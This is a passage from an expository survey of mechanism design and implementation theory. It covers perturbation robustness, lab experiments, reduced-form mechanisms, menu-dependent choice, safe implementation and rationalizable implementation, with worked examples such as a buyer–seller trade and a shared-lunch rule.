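Players may also stop telling the truth. Suppose the seller's signal is wrong about 1% of the time and the buyer's only about 0.01%. If the buyer always told the truth, a seller with a high signal who heard "L" would trust the buyer's better information and put the probability of L at 99.5%. The seller would not challenge, so a buyer with a high signal would lie. Aghion and colleagues proved that for every function that Moore and Repullo's simple mechanism implements, some sequence of vanishing perturbations has no sequential equilibria that approach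 truth-telling by both players. Equilibria in which players sometimes lie could still produce the right outcomes.

These results affect a dispute about why contracts are incomplete. Maskin and Tirole had argued that parties who can foresee their possible payoffs can use a stage mechanism to make payments depend on facts that no court can verify. Such mechanisms now look fragile, but the theorems show only that some pattern of doubt undermines them. A designer who knew what the parties were unsure about might be able to rule out that pattern.

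Virtual implementation avoids the problem in theory. Suppose the rule for L becomes trade with 99% probability for a payment of 10. In L the buyer slightly prefers this to certain trade at 10.11 (−0.10 against −0.11), but in H the buyer prefers the certain trade (3.89 against 3.86), so the modified rule is monotonic. But the designer must sometimes stop a trade that both parties want, and they would have good reason to renegotiate.

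Aghion and colleagues suggest ownership as another solution when information is far from complete. In their model, a seller can invest to make a high value more likely, and only the buyer learns the value. If trade always takes place, the buyer will report whichever value gives the lower price. The price therefore cannot depend on the value, and the seller has no reason to invest. If the seller owns the item and can use it elsewhere for the low value, the seller can demand a price just below the high value and keep the item if the buyer declines. The seller then receives almost the whole benefit of the investment.

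### A finite mechanism that survives small doubts

Only monotonic rules can pass the test, and Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues (2022) showed in *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima* that all of them can do so without an integer game if the designer may use lotteries and payments. The theorem covers two or more players, finitely many states, and players who value money equally in every state and maximise expected utility. A social choice function is implementable in mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium by a finite mechanism if and only if it is Maskin monotonic. In every equilibrium, including those in which players randomise, the outcome is the one the function selects and nobody pays anything.

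Each player submits two reports. The first describes only the player's own preferences, and the second describes everyone's. The mechanism combines the reports using three devices.

- *Challenges.* For each state that the second report may claim, and each preference that player j may report in the first, the designer fixes an outcome in advance. If j could have a preference reversal against the outcome selected in the claimed state, the fixed outcome is one that j would like no better in the claimed state but strictly better with the reported preferences. If there is no reversal, it is simply the selected outcome. Where several challenges are possible, the designer assigns each preference the best of them, so honesty in the first report is always at least as good as lying.
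- *Dictator lotteries.* A menu of lotteries gives each player a strictly better lottery for an honest first report than for a false one. All of these lotteries include a penalty that makes them worse than any ordinary outcome.
- *Payments.* If players i and j disagree about j's preferences in their second reports, j pays a large sum. Player i receives that sum if i's second report matches j's first report, and otherwise pays it too.

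The mechanism draws an ordered pair of players (i, j) at random. If their second reports name the same possible state and j's first report does not challenge it, the outcome is the one the function selects for that state. If i's second report does not fit any possible state, one of the pair's two dictator lotteries determines the outcome. In all other cases, a dictator lottery determines the outcome with a small probability, and otherwise the outcome is the one fixed for i's claimed state and j's reported preferences.

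Suppose the three students in the classroom all claim that the class is enthusiastic when it is not. An honest first report from Charlie shows that he now prefers z to x. The mechanism can then offer him z, or another outcome that serves as a challenge, without requiring him to name another topic.

The proof that no bad equilibrium exists starts from the fact that players strictly prefer to make an honest first report whenever the dictator lotteries might be used. A player can therefore lie in the first report only if all the second reports it might be compared with agree and nobody challenges.

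1. *Truth spreads.* If j's first report is certain to be honest, the payments make all the others describe j's preferences correctly in their second reports. The payments then also make j's own second report match theirs.
2. *Everyone names the same state.* If all first reports are honest, step 1 makes all second reports true. If someone might lie in the first report, the dictator lotteries must be out of play when they do, which requires everyone's second reports to agree. A further application of step 1 shows that this player cannot sometimes name a different state.
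3. *Nobody challenges that state.* A challenge would bring the lotteries into play and make all first reports honest. By step 1, the state that everyone names would then be the true one, against which an honest player has no challenge.

Monotonicity implies that if the function selected a different outcome in the true state, some player could profitably challenge the state everyone names. The outcome must therefore be the one the function selects in the true state.

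Because the mechanism is finite and the proof covers all mixed equilibria, the limits of equilibria under small perturbations also give the right outcome. This holds for Nash equilibrium and for any refinement under which every finite game has at least one equilibrium. Covering mixed equilibria matters because, as John Harsanyi showed in 1973, a mixed equilibrium can be the limit of equilibria without randomisation in nearby games where players are unsure of each other's preferences.

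Some restriction on the setting is unavoidable. Chen and colleagues cite a two-player example by Jackson. Player 1 always ranks a first, b second, and c and d equal last. Player 2 ranks a, b, d, c in θ, but in θ′ ranks b first, a second, and c and d equal last. The social choice function selects a in θ and c in θ′. It is monotonic, but any finite mechanism that implements it in pure strategies also has a mixed equilibrium in θ′ that sometimes gives a or b. Both players prefer those outcomes to c, so neither has a reason to abandon that equilibrium. If the players also value money, even arbitrarily small payments can remove it.

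With at least three players, small payments are enough to implement any function that is monotonic without them, and the theorem also extends to rules that select several outcomes. The theorem still does not cover the price rule for the buyer and the seller, because that rule is not monotonic even with lotteries and payments.

### Testing stage mechanisms in the laboratory

Aghion, Ernst Fehr, Richard Holden and Tom Wilkening tested a mechanism modelled on the buyer–seller example. Participants played it ten times as buyers or sellers. In one treatment they knew the item's value. In the other, each drew a coloured ball from an urn as a private signal of the value, which was right 90% of the time. In the preliminary results from 2009, the share of buyers who announced a low value despite a high signal fell from about 40% to 10% over the ten rounds when the value was known, but stayed above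 40% when signals were imperfect. Over the last five rounds, the share averaged 24% with a known value and 42% with imperfect signals.

The difference fits the theory, although a signal wrong one time in ten is a much larger disturbance than the theorems require. But many buyers lied even when they knew the value, which small doubts about the state cannot explain. According to *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, a substantial share of the lies came from people who doubted that their partners would act rationally. Many buyers believed that lying would earn them more on average.

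Such beliefs are not absurd, because in the numerical example a successful lie earns the buyer 4, a challenged one loses 1, and the truth earns zero. The buyer therefore gains on average from lying if the chance of a challenge is below 80%. As in the original three-stage mechanism, the seller will challenge only if fairly confident that the buyer will accept.

The seller also risks retaliation from the buyer. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that large fines provoked retaliation against legitimate challenges. Larger fines strengthen the incentive to be honest in theory, but they also give the buyer more reason to retaliate. Their model of retaliation explained the pattern and helped them design a more robust mechanism, which achieved high rates of truth-telling and efficiency.

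Some stage mechanisms do better. Echenique and Núñez (2022), in *Price & Choose*, cite experiments on "shortlisting", where one player proposes a list of options and the other picks from it. Subgame perfect equilibrium predicted behaviour well there. Shortlisting has only two stages and no payments, so players have no fines to resent. But in experiments on allocating an indivisible good with payments, second movers tended to act against the first mover's interests.

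Echenique and Núñez also mention that Chen and colleagues (2023) use two-stage mechanisms with lotteries to achieve full implementation under *initial rationalizability*. Under this concept, players assume at the start that everyone is rational, but may drop that assumption after a surprising move. A seller who hears an irrational lie therefore need not trust the buyer to be rational at the next stage.

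## Mechanisms described by the outcomes a deviator can reach, 2002 to 2026

The inclusion test implies that messages affect Nash equilibrium only through the opportunity sets they generate for players. Since 2002, several economists have started from these sets instead of from messages. This shortens some proofs and extends the theory to people with no fixed ranking of outcomes and to designers who care what happens when somebody deviates.

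### Mechanisms without messages

Miyagawa's *Reduced-Form Implementation* (2002) described a mechanism by a set of positions and, for each position, the outcomes each player can obtain and the outcomes that are admissible. (Miyagawa calls the positions "states", but they are not descriptions of preferences.) An equilibrium is a position and an outcome admissible in it such that no player can obtain an outcome they like better.

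In a competitive market, a position is a list of prices, each person can obtain whatever they can afford, and every feasible allocation is admissible. An ordinary mechanism also fits the description, with strategy profiles as positions and g(s) as the only admissible outcome at a profile s.

With this wider notion of a mechanism, a rule is implementable if and only if it is Maskin monotonic. Monotonicity is necessary for the same reason as before. The proof that it is sufficient uses a mechanism with a position (a, θ) for every state θ and every outcome a that F selects in θ. At this position, only a is admissible, and player i can obtain the outcomes in Lᵢ(a, θ) by deviating. If F selects a in the true state θ*, then (a, θ*) is an equilibrium position. Conversely, if (a, θ) is an equilibrium position in θ*, then Lᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ*) for every player i, so F selects a in θ* by monotonicity.

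This is the agreement rule of Maskin's canonical mechanism without the other two rules, which deal with conflicting announcements. Such conflicts cannot occur here because all players take the same position as given. The proof therefore needs neither an integer game nor the no-veto-power condition, and it works for two players. Miyagawa also proved the result for equilibria that must survive deviations by coalitions.

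In a second version of the theorem, players may be able to "obtain" bundles that the economy could not supply, just as consumers with large budgets can afford such bundles. The exact condition is then weaker than Maskin monotonicity because it also counts changes in how people rank infeasible bundles. The original Walrasian rule satisfies this condition, whereas Maskin monotonicity required the constrained version of the rule.

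Miyagawa assumes that some dynamic process leads the players to a position but does not model it. The approach also omits what happens after an objection. In Maskin's voting example, voter 1 could object to a by asking for c, and c then became an unwanted equilibrium outcome because the other two voters liked it best. In the reduced form, voter 1's wish for c shows that a is unstable, and the analysis does not consider what follows. The rule counts as implementable with the full lower contour sets, although a real mechanism has to prevent voter 1 from obtaining c.

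Miyagawa thought the notion more useful for comparing institutions. For example, a mechanism can be called anonymous if people with the same endowments can obtain the same things. No anonymous mechanism of this kind always leads to an efficient amount of a public good. Suppose two people have 10 units of money each, and each has utility α√y + x, where y is total spending on the public good and x is the money the person has left. If α is 1 for one person and 3 for the other, efficiency requires y = 4. That leaves them 16 units in total, so one of them has at most 8.

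Now suppose the other person has the same preferences as the poorer one. The poorer person still has no objection, and neither does the other, who has the same opportunities and at least as much money. The allocation therefore remains an equilibrium, but the efficient amount is now 1 or 9, depending on whose preferences they share.

*Rights structures* keep the idea of positions but specify where objections lead. Murat Sertel proposed them in 2001, and Semih Koray and Kemal Yildiz later applied them to implementation. A rights structure attaches an outcome to each position and lists which players or coalitions may move from one position to another. A position is an equilibrium if nobody with the right to leave it would gain by moving. In the voting example, we can let voter 1 move from a to a position with outcome c, and let every voter move anywhere from there. In the problematic state,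 voter 1 prefers b to c and could move from c to b, so c is not an equilibrium outcome. This definition of equilibrium covers only a single move, but a player who expects others to move again might not make the first move.

### Players whose choices depend on the menu

Opportunity sets are also a natural starting point when people have no fixed ranking. In an example from de Clippel, someone resists pizza and chooses salad when those are the only options, but chooses pizza when a burger is also available. No ranking of the three dishes produces both choices.

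Let Cᵢ(S, θ) be the outcome player i chooses from a set S in state θ. A strategy profile is an equilibrium if its outcome is what every player would choose from their own opportunity set. With fixed strict rankings, this is Nash equilibrium. A social choice function f can be implemented only if there are sets Xᵢ(θ), one for each player and state, such that:

1. in θ, every player i chooses f(θ) from Xᵢ(θ);
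2. if every player i would also choose f(θ) from Xᵢ(θ) in another state θ′, then f(θ′) = f(θ).

This is consistency stated in terms of choices instead of rankings. The same proof works if we take Xᵢ(θ) to be player i's opportunity set at an equilibrium for θ.

For players with fixed strict rankings, the condition again reduces to Maskin monotonicity, because we can enlarge each set to the whole lower contour set. Part 2 still holds after this change, since a player with a fixed ranking who chooses f(θ) from the larger set in θ′ also chooses it from the smaller one. This step fails if choices depend on the menu.

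### Adding up willpower

Suppose three members of a support group must agree on a shared lunch. They have the same long-term ranking, which the designer does not know, and the rule selects the lunch they rank first. In state θ this ranking is salad, soup, pizza, burgers, but the members are tempted in the opposite order. Each member can resist at most one lunch that is more tempting than the one they choose. From any menu, they therefore pick the lunch highest in the long-term ranking for which at most one other option is more tempting.

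| Menu in θ | Each member's choice |
|---|---|
| Salad and one other lunch | Salad |
| Salad, soup and pizza | Soup |
| All four | Pizza |

Let the members' opportunity sets be {salad, soup}, {salad, pizza} and {salad, burgers}. All three members choose salad in θ, as part 1 requires. From two options, a member always picks the one that is better for the long-term goal, since at most one of them can be more tempting than the other. So if all three members still choose salad in another state, salad ranks above every alternative in the long-term ranking there, and the rule selects it, as part 2 requires. Unlike with fixed rankings, we cannot merge the sets into one, because member 1 chooses salad over soup and salad over pizza, but chooses soup when salad, soup and pizza are all available.

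A small mechanism produces these sets. The three members simultaneously choose whether to raise a hand. If all three do the same, they eat salad. Otherwise one member has acted differently from the other two, and the group eats soup if that is member 1, pizza if member 2, and burgers if member 3. From any combination of choices, each member can change the lunch to exactly one alternative, a different one for each member. For example, if only member 1 raises a hand, the lunch is soup, and members 1, 2 and 3 can change it to salad, burgers and pizza respectively. A combination is therefore an equilibrium exactly when it produces the best lunch for the long-term goal.

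A member choosing alone from the full menu would pick pizza, but under the mechanism no member has to resist more than one temptation. More generally, de Clippel proved that a mechanism can combine people's limited willpower in this way if the group is large enough.

Leonid Hurwicz had extended Maskin's theorem beyond rational players in 1986, but he defined equilibrium by comparing an outcome with each alternative separately. Korpela objected that pairwise comparisons can misdescribe people's choices. A member who could pick any of the four lunches would pick pizza, but salad would pass Hurwicz's test because it wins every pairwise comparison.

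### Sufficient conditions for menu-dependent choice

de Clippel published the theory in 2014. In the 2012 version, he showed that with three or more players, consistency is sufficient if the rule also selects any outcome that all players but one would choose from the set of all outcomes. He also gave a weaker requirement. If all players except j would choose x from the full set in θ, the rule has to select x there only if j would choose x as well, either from the full set or from Xⱼ(θ′) for some state θ′.

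The lunch rule violates even the weaker requirement, because in θ all three members would choose pizza from the full menu. In Maskin's canonical mechanism, everyone faces the full menu under the integer rule, so pizza would be an equilibrium outcome. The hand-raising mechanism works because it never offers anyone more than two options.

Korpela generalised condition μ by replacing "finds best" with "chooses". With three or more players, the new condition is sufficient however they choose. It is also necessary if players who choose an option from a menu would also choose it from any smaller menu containing it. Otherwise, the old argument for part (iii) of condition μ fails. That argument requires that if everyone would choose an outcome from all those a mechanism can produce, they would also choose it from their own opportunity sets. In the lunch mechanism, everyone would choose pizza from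 the full menu, but pizza is not an equilibrium outcome. Korpela's own example of this has two players, one of whom applies two criteria in turn.

Menu effects can even help a designer. Suppose a hiring committee considers several good candidates, each of whom has a weaker lookalike. Some members are subject to the *attraction effect*, meaning they choose a good candidate when that candidate's lookalike is on the menu. de Clippel considers a rule under which one member, i, decides unless i is subject to this effect, in which case another member, j, decides. The designer can achieve this by offering i all the good candidates and the lookalike of the one j would choose. If i is subject to the effect, i picks j's candidate. Otherwise i ignores the lookalike and picks a personal favourite.

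This rule is implementable, and j has some influence on it. The dictatorship result for players with fixed rankings would rule out such influence.

It is less clear what efficiency should mean without rankings. De Clippel defines x as efficient if each person can be assigned a menu from which they would choose x, and the menus together contain every outcome. When people have fixed strict rankings, this is ordinary Pareto efficiency. The rule that selects all efficient outcomes is Nash implementable even when choices depend on the menu. Salad is efficient in θ because of the three pairs above, but pizza is too, because every member chooses it from the full menu. De Clippel accepts that someone who is sure the members are giving in to temptation could reasonably deny that pizza is efficient.

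### When coalitions can deviate

The lunch mechanism relies on members acting alone. Any two members can reach any of the four lunches by coordinating, and each would choose pizza from that menu. In *Behavioral strong implementation*, Hayashi, Jain and colleagues (2023) showed that no mechanism can achieve the long-term goal once coalitions can form, because the whole group can always reach every outcome.

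In their definition, an equilibrium must survive deviations by individuals and by coalitions. A coalition can overturn the equilibrium outcome a if its members can jointly reach some outcome b and each member would choose b and reject a from some menu. Each member's menu must include b and everything that member could obtain alone, but nothing that the coalition cannot reach. When all players have fixed rankings, the definition coincides with Robert Aumann's *strong equilibrium*, in which no coalition can make all its members better off.

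Coalitions can also remove unwanted equilibria. With fixed rankings, Maskin monotonicity is still necessary. If a coalition abandons a for b in θ′, all its members prefer b there. At least one of them liked b no better than a in θ, or the coalition would have abandoned a in θ too. That member's preference reversal is the one Maskin monotonicity requires. But if choices depend on the menu, a coalition choosing from its larger menu may reject an outcome that every member would keep when acting alone. Consistency of individual opportunity sets is then no longer necessary, and Hayashi and colleagues replace it with a condition that includes the coalitions' opportunity sets.

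### Deviations with acceptable outcomes

Consistency allows an opportunity set to contain terrible outcomes, provided the player would not choose them. Many mechanisms therefore rely on threats of large fines or of getting nothing. But players make mistakes, and a designer may be unable or unwilling to carry out such threats. Gavan and Penta (2023), in *Safe Implementation*, therefore add a set A(θ) of acceptable outcomes for each state θ, which always includes the outcomes the rule selects. A mechanism *safely implements* a rule up to k deviations if it fully implements the rule and, whenever at most k players depart from an equilibrium for θ, the outcome is still in A(θ).

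The acceptable punishments depend on the state, which the designer does not know. So the mechanism has to get players to reveal the state using only punishments acceptable in that state.

For a rule that selects a single outcome in each state, the central condition is *comonotonicity*. Let a be the outcome that F selects in θ, and suppose that Lᵢ(a, θ) ∩ A(θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ′) for every player i. Then:

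1. F must also select a in θ′;
2. every outcome in A(θ) must also belong to A(θ′).

Part 1 is stronger than Maskin monotonicity because only acceptable outcomes can justify dropping a. It is necessary for the same reason as monotonicity, except that the mechanism's safety also keeps each player's opportunity set at an equilibrium for θ inside A(θ). The equilibrium that produces a in θ therefore remains an equilibrium in θ′.

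Part 2 uses the fact that any outcome within k deviations of this equilibrium must also be acceptable in θ′. If A is as strict as safe implementation allows, the outcomes within k deviations of the equilibria for θ together make up all of A(θ). If A is more permissive, part 2 may fail.

### Three firms and a threat the authority cannot use

Gavan and Penta give an example with a competition authority and three firms, each a monopolist in its own country. Firms 1 and 2 could operate anywhere, but firm 3 is deep in debt and can operate only at home. The authority can keep the status quo (a), open all the markets to competition (b), or let firm 3 go bankrupt, in which case the other two split its market and its debts (c). The firms' rankings of these outcomes depend on whether demand in country 3 is low, medium or high.

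| Demand | Firms 1 and 2 | Firm 3 | Acceptable | Desired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | a, b, c | a, c, b | a, b | a |
| Medium | b, a, c | a, b, c | a, b | b |
| High | c, a, b | a, b, c | a, b, c | b |

The authority wants competition unless all the firms rank the status quo first. Without the safety requirement, this rule is Nash implementable. It violates no-veto-power when demand is high, because firms 1 and 2 then rank c first. But the rule is monotonic, and Sjöström's test for condition μ deletes nothing from the firms' lower contour sets.

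The rule is not safely implementable if bankruptcy is unacceptable when demand is low or medium. Suppose demand is high but the firms play the equilibrium for low demand, which produces a. All three firms prefer a to b, so a firm would deviate only to obtain c. To keep this from being an equilibrium when demand is high, the mechanism must let firm 1 or 2 obtain c by deviating. But when demand is low, the same deviation would lead to a bankruptcy that the authority cannot accept.

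When demand is low, the acceptable outcomes are a and b. Every firm prefers a to b whether demand is low or high, so Part 1 of comonotonicity requires the rule to select a in both cases. If the authority accepts this, the rule becomes a majority vote between a and b, which a mechanism can safely implement without using c.

### When safety is possible

Gavan and Penta also extend the no-veto-power condition. Their condition, *safe no-veto*, applies when all players, or all but one, find x best in state θ among the outcomes acceptable in some state θ′. It requires that the rule select x in θ and that every outcome be acceptable in θ. With at least three players, comonotonicity and safe no-veto are sufficient for safe implementation up to any k smaller than half the number of players. The theorem also covers rules that select several outcomes, if part 2 of comonotonicity holds whenever at least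 one selected outcome satisfies the premise. The necessary condition is weaker because it applies only when all selected outcomes satisfy the premise.

The proof adapts the canonical mechanism. A single dissenter j can obtain only the outcomes in Lⱼ(a, θ) ∩ A(θ), and a group of at most k dissenters can obtain only those in A(θ). The players who still agree form a majority, so the mechanism can identify the state they reported. In the remaining cases, it uses an integer contest that can lead to any outcome. Safe no-veto therefore requires every outcome to be acceptable in states where such a contest could have an equilibrium.

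Requiring safety restricts implementation very little in some economic settings. Suppose people consume two divisible goods and their preferences satisfy *single crossing*, meaning that a higher type always needs more of one good to make up for losing a unit of the other. With at least three people, any social choice function that always selects an allocation in the interior of the feasible set is safely implementable, even if only allocations very close to the selected one are acceptable.

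This works because the indifference curves of different types cross at the selected bundle, so a tiny change to the bundle is enough for a preference reversal. In Serrano's market example, the second consumer's utility changed from xy to x²y. The bundle (6.1, 5.9) is slightly worse than (6, 6) under xy (35.99 against 36) and better under x²y (about 219.5 against 216). We could make the difference between the bundles as small as we like.

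But if the selected outcome is the only one acceptable after a deviation in even one state, a social choice function can be implemented only if it is constant. Players in that state could obtain nothing else by deviating, so their equilibrium strategies would also be an equilibrium in every other state. Rules that select several outcomes can avoid this problem, because a deviation may lead from one selected outcome to another. In an example from Gavan and Penta with four players and two states, the rule selects every outcome that at least half the players rank first, and a mechanism implements it with only selected outcomes acceptable after a deviation.

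Kfir Eliaz studied a related requirement in 2002, under which the outcome must remain one the rule selects even when up to k players are faulty. He also required players' strategies to remain optimal when up to k others are faulty. Fewer strategy profiles meet this second requirement as k rises, so unwanted equilibria can disappear, and a rule may be implementable for a larger k but not for a smaller one. In safe implementation, the solution concept does not change with k, so raising k can only make implementation harder.

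### When safety is impossible

One of Gavan and Penta's negative results holds for every solution concept. Suppose all combinations of strict rankings are possible, and there are at least two outcomes but no more outcomes than players. If an outcome is unacceptable whenever some player ranks it last, then no social choice function is safely implementable. This is because in some state every outcome is somebody's last choice, so even the outcome that the function selects is unacceptable. This standard is therefore too strict for such a wide range of preferences, whether or not anybody deviates.

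Their other negative result assumes Nash equilibrium and depends on what a deviating player can obtain. If all strict rankings are possible and a social choice function selects each outcome in some state, safe implementation requires every outcome to be acceptable in every state. With at least three outcomes, any such function that can be safely implemented must be dictatorial. Let x be the outcome selected in state θ, and let y be any other outcome. Suppose that in another state the dictator ranks y first and x second, while everyone else ranks x first. The function selects y there, so the strategies that produce x in equilibrium in θ cannot be an equilibrium in the new state. Only the dictator would want to leave x, and only for y. The dictator must therefore be able to obtain y by deviating from those strategies, so y has to be acceptable in θ.

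## Rationalizable and level-k players, 2011 to 2025

In a Nash equilibrium, each player chooses a best reply to their beliefs about what the others will do, and those beliefs are correct. People facing an unfamiliar mechanism may have little basis for correct beliefs. *Rationalizability* drops the requirement that beliefs be correct and assumes only that players choose best replies to some belief, know that the others do too, know that the others know this, and so on.

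### Deleting messages round by round

For a given mechanism and state θ, let S⁰ contain every message of every player. Given Sᵏ, let Sᵏ⁺¹ contain the messages that are a best reply in θ to some belief that the other players send only messages in Sᵏ. The messages that survive every round are *rationalizable*. We write S(θ) for the set of rationalizable messages and Sᵢ(θ) for those of player i. In a finite mechanism, this procedure is the same as the iterated deletion of strictly dominated strategies that Abreu and Matsushima used. In an infinite mechanism, deletion may have to continue after all the finite rounds.

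The procedure deletes no messages in the classroom mechanism. In θ₁, Ann plays U if she expects L and W, and D if she expects L and E. Bob plays L if he expects U and W, and R if he expects D and W. Charlie plays W if he expects U and L, and E if he expects D and R. Every message also survives in θ₂. The professor could therefore end up teaching any of the four topics in either state, even though each state has only one Nash equilibrium.

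A mechanism implements a social choice function f in rationalizable strategies if, in every state θ, rationalizable messages exist and every combination of them leads to f(θ). From here on, outcomes may be lotteries, and players maximise expected utility.

### Strict Maskin monotonicity

Bergemann, Morris and Tercieux (2011), in *Rationalizable implementation*, showed that a social choice function implementable in rationalizable strategies must satisfy a slightly stronger version of Maskin's condition. A function f is *strictly Maskin monotonic* if, whenever f(θ) ≠ f(θ′), some player strictly prefers f(θ) to some lottery y in state θ and strictly prefers y to f(θ) in state θ′. Maskin's condition allows the player to be indifferent between f(θ) and y in state θ.

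To prove that the condition is necessary, suppose a mechanism implements f and no player has such a reversal. So any lottery that a player finds strictly worse than f(θ) in θ is no better than f(θ) for that player in θ′. We need to show f(θ) = f(θ′).

1. Take a message m in Sᵢ(θ). It is a best reply in θ to some belief that allows only the others' messages in S(θ). Since the mechanism implements f, player i is certain that m will lead to f(θ).
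2. Compare m with another message m̃, keeping the belief the same. If m̃ is also a best reply in θ, it belongs to Sᵢ(θ) too and leads to f(θ) as well. If it is not, it leads to a lottery that is strictly worse in θ and therefore no better in θ′. So m is still a best reply to this belief in θ′.
3. We now show by induction that S(θ) ⊆ Sᵏ for every k, where Sᵏ is what remains in θ′ after k rounds. This is true for k = 0, because S⁰ contains everything. If it is true for k, the belief in step 1 allows only messages in Sᵏ, so by step 2 the message m is also in Sᵏ⁺¹.
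4. All the messages in S(θ) therefore survive in θ′, where they still lead to f(θ). Since the mechanism implements f, it follows that f(θ) = f(θ′).

The induction also covers infinite mechanisms, because a set contained in every earlier Sᵏ is contained in their intersection.

Two steps of the proof rely on f selecting a single outcome. In step 1, this ensures that the belief leads to one outcome instead of a mixture of several, and in step 2, that every other best reply leads to the same outcome. The reversal has to be strict for the same reason. If an honest player were indifferent between f(θ) and the outcome of an objection, objecting would be a best reply, and the wrong outcome would be rationalizable.

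The difference between the two conditions is small when the designer can use lotteries. Suppose a player is indifferent between f(θ) and y in θ, but prefers y in θ′. If some outcome is worse than f(θ) for this player in θ, mixing a small chance of it into y produces a lottery that the player strictly prefers to f(θ) in θ′ but finds strictly worse in θ. The conditions can therefore differ only if f(θ) is the worst outcome in θ for every player who could object.

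### A mechanism in which disagreement has no best reply

Bergemann and colleagues also proved that, with three or more players, strict Maskin monotonicity is sufficient if f is *responsive*, meaning that it selects a different outcome in every state, and satisfies *no worst alternative*, meaning that it never gives any player their worst outcome.

The mechanism resembles Maskin's canonical one. If all players announce the same state θ and the integer 1, the outcome is f(θ). A single dissenter j can ask for any lottery in Lⱼ(f(θ), θ), but gets a bad lottery instead with a probability that shrinks as j's integer rises. In all other cases, the player with the highest integer chooses the outcome, again with a small chance of getting something bad. The no-worst-alternative condition lets the designer choose the bad lotteries so that every player always wants to make them less likely.

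A player who thinks disagreement is possible therefore has no best reply, because a higher integer would always be better. Only players who are certain of agreement can have a rationalizable message. Suppose the class is unenthusiastic (θ₂). Charlie would falsely report θ₁ only if he were certain that Ann and Bob would too, but then he would do better to object and ask for topic z. So Charlie never reports θ₁. Ann and Bob then cannot be certain that everyone will report θ₁, so they don't report it either. Only honest reports are rationalizable, and the professor teaches t.

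The classroom rule is thus implementable in rationalizable strategies, although the small mechanism fails. But the proof relies on the absence of best replies even more heavily than Maskin's does, so anyone who finds integer games unconvincing will object to it for the same reason.

### Removing the two assumptions

Responsiveness excludes many ordinary rules, including any rule with more states than outcomes. Xiong (2023), in *Rationalizable implementation of social choice functions*, explains why the mechanism needs it. Suppose f selects the same outcome in θ₂ and θ₃, and that when θ₂ is true, everyone reporting θ₂ and everyone reporting θ₃ are both equilibria. This is harmless in Nash implementation, but rationalizable players may hold different beliefs, so some may report θ₂ while others report θ₃, which can lead to a bad lottery.

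The solution is to sort the states into groups with one outcome per group, and to treat reports of different states in the same group as agreement. Whenever the true state is outside a group, some player must be able to object to every state in it. Bergemann and colleagues required a single lottery that this player could use against all the states in the group. Xiong let the lottery depend on which state a neighbour of the objector reports, and proved that this weaker requirement is necessary and sufficient if f satisfies the no-worst-alternative condition.

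The other assumption matters because a player who gets their worst outcome can't do worse by changing their message. Suppose f(θ) is the worst outcome for player i in θ. Player i has some rationalizable message, which leads to f(θ) against a belief about the others' rationalizable messages. Any other message does at least as well against that belief, so all of i's messages are rationalizable in θ, and the outcome must be f(θ) whatever i sends. Xiong calls such a player inactive in θ, and in his mechanism only the active players have to agree on θ.

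However, the designer does not know the true state, so does not know whose messages to ignore. Xiong's condition for responsive functions requires that we can eliminate the false states one at a time. To eliminate a state, we need a player who has a strict preference reversal against it and is active in all the remaining states, including the true one.

The order of elimination can matter. Suppose only player i can object to θ₂, and i is inactive in θ₁. As long as the others might all report θ₁, i can justify reporting θ₂, because i's report makes no difference if they do. Another player therefore has to eliminate θ₁ before i can eliminate θ₂. If no player is ever inactive, the order does not matter and the condition reduces to strict Maskin monotonicity. In Xiong's view, this explains why the conditions for Nash equilibrium and rationalizability had looked so similar.

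One more requirement applies if only one player i is active in some state θ. Player i can then obtain f(θ) by sending a message from that state, whatever the others do. If the others send messages that are rationalizable in θ″ while the true state is θ′, and i cannot do better than f(θ), then their messages and i's form an equilibrium in θ′, so f(θ′) must equal f(θ). Hence, if f(θ) ≠ f(θ′), then for every θ″ there must be a lottery that i likes no better than f(θ″) in θ″ but strictly prefers to f(θ) in θ′.

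With three or more players, these requirements together, stated for groups of states, are necessary and sufficient without either extra assumption. Like condition μ, the result takes some work to apply, because the condition does not specify how to group the states, and ten states can be grouped in 115,975 ways. *Two-player rationalizable implementation* (Jain, Korpela and Lombardi, 2025) gives an algorithm similar to Sjöström's test. It is designed for two players, but a similar procedure can find the groups when there are more.

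They also show that implementation with two players is harder in rationalizable strategies than in Nash equilibrium. When the two players' reports conflict, the designer has to choose an outcome w that discourages both from deviating. For Nash equilibrium, a deviator only needs to be indifferent between w and the selected outcome. Under rationalizability, indifference makes the deviation a best reply, so w has to be the selected outcome itself. That choice may create an unwanted equilibrium in another state. In their example, two parties with opposed preferences have to choose an arbitrator, and the rule is implementable in Nash equilibrium but not in rationalizable strategies.

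### Rules that select several outcomes

In *Rationalizable Implementation of Correspondences*, Kunimoto and Serrano found that rationalizable implementation largely stops resembling Nash implementation when a rule can select several outcomes. The four-outcome version of their example follows.

| State | Player 1 | Player 2 | Rule selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | a, b, c, d | a, c, d, b | a, b, c, d |
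| θ′ | a, b, c, d | a, d, b, c | a |

The rule is not Maskin monotonic, because it drops b and d in θ′ although neither has fallen relative to any other outcome in either player's ranking. Yet a small mechanism implements it in rationalizable strategies. Player 1 chooses a row and player 2 chooses a column.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | b | b | c | d |
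| Row 2 | c | b | b | d |
| Row 3 | b | c | b | d |
| Row 4 | d | d | d | a |

In θ, every message is a best reply to some message of the other player. Player 2's best replies to rows 1, 2, 3 and 4 are columns 3, 1, 2 and 4 respectively, and for player 1 each row is a best reply to the column with the same number. All four outcomes are therefore possible. Outcome d, for instance, occurs if player 1 picks row 1 expecting column 1 while player 2 picks column 4 expecting row 4. Both players act rationally on mistaken expectations. In θ′, column 4 is best for player 2 against every row, so only column 4 survives the first round of elimination. Player 1 then picks row 4, and the outcome is a.

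The necessary condition is *uniform monotonicity*, which requires that F(θ) ⊆ F(θ′) whenever Lᵢ(x, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(x, θ′) for every player i and every outcome x in F(θ). Maskin monotonicity applies to each selected outcome separately, whereas under uniform monotonicity a preference reversal involving one selected outcome can justify dropping others. In the example, player 2 prefers c to d in θ and d to c in θ′, and this reversal alone lets the rule drop b and d as well as c. The two conditions are the same for rules that select a single outcome.

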